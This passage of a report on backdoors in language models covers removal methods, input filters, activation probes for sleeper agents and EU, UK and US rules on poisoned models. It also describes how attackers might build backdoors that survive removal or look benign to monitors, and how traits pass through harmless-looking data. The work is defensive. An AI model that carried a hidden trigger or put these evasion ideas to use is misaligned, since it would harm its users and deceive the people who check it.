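Lin and colleagues' method, Locphylax, is meant to work without the engineer having to guess the attacker's goal. The engineer plants two back doors that produce the same harmless phrase, "What can I say". An extra term in the training makes the model's final-layer activity more similar for the two triggers. In their experiments, the attacker's unknown trigger tended to produce similar activity and the same harmless phrase. The engineer then trains the model to give normal answers to inputs with the two known triggers, and the unknown trigger loses its effect too.

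The main test used film reviews and three lengths of trigger. These are averages over the three, with an older weight-mixing method, Fine-Mixing, for comparison:

| Model | Attack success rate before | After clean fine-tuning | After Fine-Mixing | After Locphylax | Clean accuracy before | After Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 93.5% | 94.6% |
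| Llama-3-8B | 94.3% | 90.3% | 27.5% | 2.9% | 95.1% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 9.4% | 4.4% | 94.3% | 94.4% |

Lin and colleagues also looked for the layer of Qwen that the old trigger relied on. It was layer 18 before they planted the new back doors and layer 4 afterwards, the same layer the new triggers used. This supports their explanation that the new back doors take over the old one's pathway, although they examined only one trigger this way.

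### Attackers who know the defence

None of these three groups tested a back door designed to survive the treatment. Bouger and colleagues and Iwahana and colleagues both describe how an attacker might try to build one, by making the hidden trigger change the model's activity in a very different direction from a typical dummy.

Lin and colleagues do report what they call an adaptive attack, in which the model first writes a refusal and only then gives the harmful answer. Locphylax reduced the attack's success rate to zero on two models. But delaying the harmful answer does not target the clustering that the defence depends on, and the test had only 26 examples. A back door that still worked 11% of the time would have about a 5% chance of failing on all 26.

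Chen and colleagues report that their merging method withstood adaptive attacks. Independent tests would be more convincing, especially since an attacker can try out a defense in advance. Lin and colleagues have published their code, as have Iwahana and colleagues, so an attacker could privately run either treatment on many back-doored models and release one whose back door survives.

### TrojAI's removal rounds

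IARPA added back-door removal to TrojAI in 2022, when it extended the programme for a second phase. A tool had to disable the trigger while changing the model's accuracy as little as possible, so that an organisation could still use a model somebody had tampered with. Both results have to be measured, because a tool could disable any trigger by setting every weight to zero, or preserve accuracy by leaving the model untouched.

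The programme's tools reduced the threat, but a defender could not be certain that a treated model was clean. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a back door without harming normal performance is an unsolved scientific problem.

They also question some of the conditions under which researchers test removal methods. Some methods need examples of poisoned inputs, which an attacker will not provide. Most need clean data, which is cheap for everyday photographs but can be expensive for medical images. For systems in use, they suggest combining a fast filter that rejects suspicious inputs with a slower repair process that later learns from the rejected ones.

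### Filtering the inputs

A filter leaves the back door in place and tries to keep the trigger from reaching it. ONION, which Qi and others introduced in 2021, looks for words that do not belong in a sentence. As Hasan and Hossain explain, it uses the small language model GPT-2 to calculate the sentence's perplexity, then removes each word in turn and calculates it again:

suspicion of a word = perplexity with the word − perplexity without it.

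Suppose the review "The film was zq wonderful" has a perplexity of 900. Without "zq" the perplexity drops to 120, so "zq" scores 780. Without "wonderful" it drops only to 850, so "wonderful" scores 50. With a threshold of 200, the filter deletes "zq" and passes the rest to the model.

In tests with five attacks on older text classifiers, ONION lowered attack success rates by more than 40% on average and lowered accuracy on clean text by about 1%. It fails when the trigger is a grammatical pattern or a natural substitute for another word, because no single word looks out of place. It also failed against the attack that spreads its trigger words over different parts of the prompt. It would presumably miss a trigger that is a topic or a date too.

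STRIP, which Gao and others published in 2019, does a similar job for pictures. It blends the incoming picture with many unrelated ones and records the label the model gives each blend. Blending soon makes an ordinary stop sign unrecognisable, so the labels vary. If a sticker on the sign triggers a back door, the label may remain "speed limit" in nearly every blend. STRIP rejects inputs whose labels vary too little. On three standard collections of small pictures, it missed fewer than 1% of the triggered inputs when set to reject 1% of the clean ones. It works less well against a trigger that affects only one kind of object, since blending may also hide the object.

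Another filter for text, IMBERT, uses the classifier's gradients or attention to find the words that most influenced its answer, and hides the suspicious ones. Hasan and Hossain report that it identified inserted triggers with up to 98.5% accuracy, but it too failed against triggers based on sentence structure.

### Probes

A probe reads a model's internal activity while the model is working and estimates whether it is about to misbehave. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers built probes for the models from the Sleeper Agents experiment. They recorded the activity when the model answered "yes" and when it answered "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The difference between the two averages gave a direction, and the score for any later input was

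score = (μ_yes − μ_no) · h,

where h is the activity on that input. The question had nothing to do with the trigger or with insecure code. Even so, the score separated inputs that would set off the back door from those that would not with a ROC-AUC above 0.99.

The researchers cautioned that this might depend on how they made the back doors. Training a model to switch between two very different behaviours may create an unusually clear internal signal, which a back door made in another way might lack. Later results partly support that caution. Li and colleagues found that adding a trigger to a harmful request could make the model's activity look much like its activity on harmless requests. The activity monitor that Boisvert and colleagues tried on AI agents flagged nearly every harmless task.

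### After a positive scan

An engineer whose scanner flags a model can try to repair it, restrict what it may do, or replace it. The flag may be a false alarm, but an easy repair can still make sense. Chen and colleagues found that their merging method did not reduce the accuracy of clean models, so the engineer can use it without first proving that there is a back door. The theoretical methods that remove back doors without detecting them don't require that proof either.

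The hard part is checking whether the repair worked. If the scanner has found a candidate trigger that works, the engineer can measure its success rate before and after the repair. Without one, disabling a dummy trigger is poor evidence that the hidden back door is gone. In the test where the two had different goals, the dummy's success rate fell to 2% or less in all three models, but the hidden back door still worked 48% to 84% of the time.

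Even a low remaining rate may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. If a repaired back door works 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

Repair is therefore reasonable for a model that sorts holiday photographs, where one wrong label matters little, but a poor choice for an agent that holds passwords. Tighter permissions limit the damage while the engineer investigates, and some should stay in place after a repair.

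Discarding the model is the safest choice when a clean replacement is available, and it often takes little work. A company that fine-tuned a public model can return to the original and fine-tune it again in hours or days. A customer who suspects a supplier's version can fine-tune a trusted base model instead. But if the back door came from poisoned fine-tuning examples, reusing them would put it back, so the company must first find and remove the bad examples or replace everything from the suspect source. If the poison was in the pretraining text, most buyers would have to choose a different base model, because few could afford to repeat the pretraining.

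## What do laws and standards require of those who build and deploy models?

The European Union's AI Act will require companies that build high-risk AI systems to protect them against poisoned data and poisoned models, but not before December 2027. Developers of the largest general-purpose models already have a legal duty to keep those models secure. Neither provision expressly requires anyone to scan a finished model for a hidden trigger. The British and American guidance on the subject is voluntary.

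### What Article 15(5) covers

In the European Commission's text, *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The protections must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning (manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training"), adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

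The paragraph does not use the term "back door", but data poisoning and model poisoning are the usual ways to plant one. A back-doored model that a developer downloads and fine-tunes is a poisoned pre-trained component. An edit to the weights of a finished model, as in Microsoft's Lazarus attack, does not clearly fit either description, though the general duty would probably cover it. The dishonest trainer in the BadNets study is a harder case, because the customer had authorised it to train the model.

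Since the listed measures include detection, a regulator could reasonably ask how a company looks for poisoned models. But the measures apply only "where appropriate", so the company could argue that a scan would not suit its system, and the article sets no method or detection rate. The article is more definite about accuracy, which the instructions for use must state, but a back-doored model could easily meet that requirement.

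Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compared the Act with research on machine learning and found shortcomings in its provisions for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They point out that a model's outputs can change unexpectedly because of an attack or for ordinary reasons. The Act deals with errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in another. A company whose scanner flags a model may not know which paragraph applies, since the scanner may have found a planted trigger or a shortcut the model learned from clean data.

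### Which systems, and when

Article 15 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it, largely because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, set new dates. The examples and original dates below are from the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

| High-risk systems | Examples | Original date | New date |
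|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Employment, education, law enforcement, credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products listed in Annex I | Toys, medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

These duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, a bank hires a company to train its loan model. The bank would probably count as the provider, so it would have to guard against its own contractor.

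Most systems already on the market are exempt. A recruitment tool that went on sale in 2026 comes under Article 15 only if its design changes significantly after 2 December 2027. According to Cooley, the exemption applies to a whole type or model, so a company can keep selling new copies of an unchanged design. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

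Many other systems fall outside Article 15. The European Union moved machinery to a separate set of rules and narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude functions that only assist users or improve performance. An ordinary coding agent would usually belong to neither group in the table, although experiments have shown that a back-doored one can delete a project or give an attacker control of the computer.

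A product may also meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. A high-risk system that satisfies that law's essential requirements counts as satisfying Article 15's requirements, but only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements. A declaration that covered only passwords and software updates would not show whether the model is protected against poisoning.

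### The draft standard for Article 15(5)

A European standard is meant to supply the details. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft from two of Europe's standards organisations, covers the cybersecurity of AI systems and follows the wording of Article 15(5). It has separate clauses on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control for both data poisoning and model poisoning. Its definition of data poisoning extends to the documents a system retrieves while in use, so it would cover some attacks on an agent's stored memory as well as attacks on training.

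The draft also has a clause on "poisoning resistance testing", which could mean two different tests. In one, a developer would add known poison to its own training data and measure how much the model changes, to see how well the training process resists poisoning. That would not reveal a back door that arrived in a downloaded model. To find one, the developer would need the second kind of test, which examines the model itself.

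The introduction to the draft states that the standard does not guarantee protection against all attacks. It also accommodates companies that cannot run a given test. It notes that techniques are more mature for some types of system than for others, and it allows providers to use alternative measures if they justify them in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible because scanners perform unevenly, but two companies could both follow the standard while only one scans its models.

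The public enquiry on the draft ran until 15 July 2026, according to the German standards body's page *Artificial intelligence* (DIN, 2026). CEN and CENELEC (2025) had decided the previous October to speed up their work on AI. If national members approve a draft at the enquiry stage, it can skip the usual formal vote, with comments held for the next version. An objection that the poisoning tests are too weak might therefore not change the first edition. Once the EU lists a finished standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law.

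### Duties for the largest models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 115* extends this protection to the model's whole life where appropriate, and its *Recital 114* calls for adversarial testing by the developer or outsiders. These duties have applied since August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to models or order recalls began a year later.

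The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, that gives

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (260 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²²,

about 500 times below the threshold. Smaller open models, which many companies download and fine-tune, can therefore fall well outside these rules. The experts who led the drafting of the accompanying code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

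Companies may use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that they comply. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it commit to checking their training data "for indications of tampering" to reduce the risk of sabotage. They also commit to screening staff who might gain access to unreleased weights, keeping a register of every stored copy, encrypting the weights and limiting who can access them.

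Most of these measures are meant to prevent model theft, though some also make tampering harder by restricting access to the weights. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), an example based on the code and published by the AI evaluation group METR, drops the security requirements for a model less capable than one that anyone can already download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little, but not for tampering, because a back door in the weaker model could still harm everyone who uses it.

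The code also requires evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, a standard they cannot meet against somebody who planted a trigger and knows what it is. But it provides for them to see the model's internal activity, gradients and relevant training data where appropriate, which is enough access for many existing scanners. Evaluators must assess the risks of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. A trigger that switched off a model's refusals could affect several of these risks, but the code leaves evaluators to decide whether to scan for one.

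The reporting rules would be stricter if a back door caused real damage. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, or within two days if the breach seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The final report must analyse the cause, including the inputs that contributed to it, so the signatory would have to look for the back door's trigger.

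### British and American guidance

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, and the government intended it to become the basis of a global standard at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). It sets a baseline for AI security in general and lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software. The 2025 taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST gives engineers and regulators common terms for attacks, including back-door poisoning, but does not require anyone to test for these attacks.

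| Text | Status in December 2026 | Closest requirement to a test for back doors |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Measures to detect poisoned data and models, where appropriate |
| Draft European standard | Draft; enquiry closed in July | A clause on testing resistance to poisoning |
| AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Adversarial testing and adequate cybersecurity |
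| EU code of practice | Voluntary | A check of the training data for tampering |
| UK code of practice | Voluntary | Baseline security that takes data poisoning into account |
| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary | None; it classifies attacks |

### What a signature proves

Companies can also keep records of a model's provenance, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since. Banerjee describes these records as signed information about how a developer trained a model and on what data, with a hash of the files at each stage.

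Suppose a company called Alder fine-tunes a model to sort patients' letters for hospitals. Alder computes the hash of the finished file, signs the hash with its secret key, and publishes the hash and signature with the model. A hospital downloads the model, checks that its hash matches the published one, and verifies the signature with Alder's public key. If an intruder has replaced the model on the download site, the hashes will not match. The intruder could also replace the published hash, but could not sign the new one without Alder's secret key.

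Now suppose a contractor put 250 poisoned examples into the data before Alder trained the model. Alder signs the model without knowing this, and the hospital's check succeeds. The signature proves that the file has not changed since somebody with Alder's key signed it, but not that the model was clean at that point. The signature still helps an investigator, who can rule out the download site and concentrate on what happened inside Alder.

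The signature also has to cover the right files. If Alder signs only the weights, an attacker could change the chat template and the check would still pass. If another company compresses the model to run on smaller computers, the file and its hash change. That company would have to sign its own version and record which original it used, or the hospital could not trace the model back to Alder.

Checking a model at download is not enough if someone can replace it later. Banerjee calls this a model-swap attack and recommends regularly comparing the hash of the weights in use with a reference hash. Even perfect records of the training data would not reveal the swap, because the attacker does not need to change that data.

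Model files in some older formats, including Python's "pickle", can run code as soon as someone opens them. Newer formats such as "safetensors" store the weights as plain numbers with a description of how to arrange them. This closes off a common route for malware, but the weights can still contain a back door.

### Using the training records to find a trigger

Good records could also make a new kind of test possible. Banerjee suggests that a developer who can be sure nobody has altered the stored training data could run all of it through the finished model and watch for bad behaviour. If the poisoned examples contain the trigger, this test will include it, which ordinary testing is very unlikely to do.

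The test would take a lot of computation for a large model. Processing text takes about two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training, so processing all the training data once would take about a third of the computation used to train the model. Generating a reply to each passage would add to that.

False alarms would be another problem. The 260 billion tokens in Souly and colleagues' largest experiment would make about 155 million passages as long as their poisoned documents. If a monitor wrongly flagged one clean passage in a thousand, it would raise about 155,000 false alarms along with at most 250 real ones. The developer could look for a phrase that recurred among the alarms, and would also need some idea of what bad behaviour to look for. The test is much more practical for fine-tuning, where there may be only a few thousand examples.

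Checking the training data would miss some attacks because the trigger is not in the data. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the behaviour of the good Terminator from the second film in the series. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the year in which the first film is set, the model adopted the goals of that film's evil Terminator. No training example had paired that year with those goals.

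In another experiment, a model that had been told to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The preference passed on only when both models came from the same base model. An attacker could use the same effect to pass on harmful behaviour through data that looks harmless, so checking the data might not reveal the tampering. A record of which model generated the numbers would at least give an investigator somewhere to start.

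### What companies have to disclose

Under the EU's rules, customers may learn little about whether a developer looked for back doors. Companies that sign the code of practice give the EU's AI Office a full report on each model, including its evaluations and security measures. They publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove details that would weaken security or reveal commercial secrets. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because it makes a company's scanner harder to evade. But a company could disclose that it had scanned a model, and for what broad types of trigger, without revealing much sensitive information.

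Microsoft and Anthropic have both published research on detecting back doors. Most of it concerns models that researchers altered to study back doors, so a customer cannot learn from it whether a particular product was scanned. Banerjee suspects, without offering evidence, that some developers are moving too fast to run even simple checks, such as comparing a model with copies saved earlier in its training. Banerjee also notes that nobody has written a framework for protecting models from tampering comparable to the research organisation RAND's report on protecting them from theft.

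The same rules apply to foreign developers that offer their models in the EU, including those that publish the weights. Anyone can scan a model with published weights, so a regulator would not have to rely on the developer's account, but it would need staff who could do the scanning. The experts who led work on the code supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team responsible for the Act to 200, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of their 2025 statement.

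### The case for and against certification

Reese and colleagues want a specialist team or a certification body to test models meant for critical systems. Either could develop skills that a hospital or a small bank could not afford. It could also keep its test methods secret, as NIST did with the hidden models in TrojAI, so that attackers could not practise against them.

The same report gives reasons to doubt the value of a certificate. Reese and colleagues describe traditional detection methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's large language models. On this evidence, a body that certified language models as free of back doors would be promising something nobody can establish. A certificate might also lead buyers to relax the restrictions on what a model can do.

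Mandatory scanning could also keep honest developers' models off the market. If one model in a thousand had a back door, and the scan had the error rates in the earlier example, a rule barring every flagged model would block about 53 clean models for each back-doored one. A regulator could reduce this harm by treating a positive scan as a reason to investigate, but someone would have to pay for the investigations.

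European law does not always require an independent assessment of products containing high-risk AI. The European Union clarified in July that manufacturers can still rely on harmonised standards instead if the law for that type of product allows it. The quality of the finished cybersecurity standard may therefore matter more than the number of certification bodies.

Much of the disagreement depends on what a certificate would state. It could state that a named team scanned a file with a particular hash on a particular date for certain kinds of trigger, and that the team's methods had found a given share of the back doors in a set of hidden test models. Present tests cannot support the broader statement that a model has no back door. A buyer could compare the narrower statement with the job the model will do, and the certificate would lapse as soon as the file changed. For critical systems,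 a requirement to commission and disclose such a test is easier to defend than a requirement to pass it.
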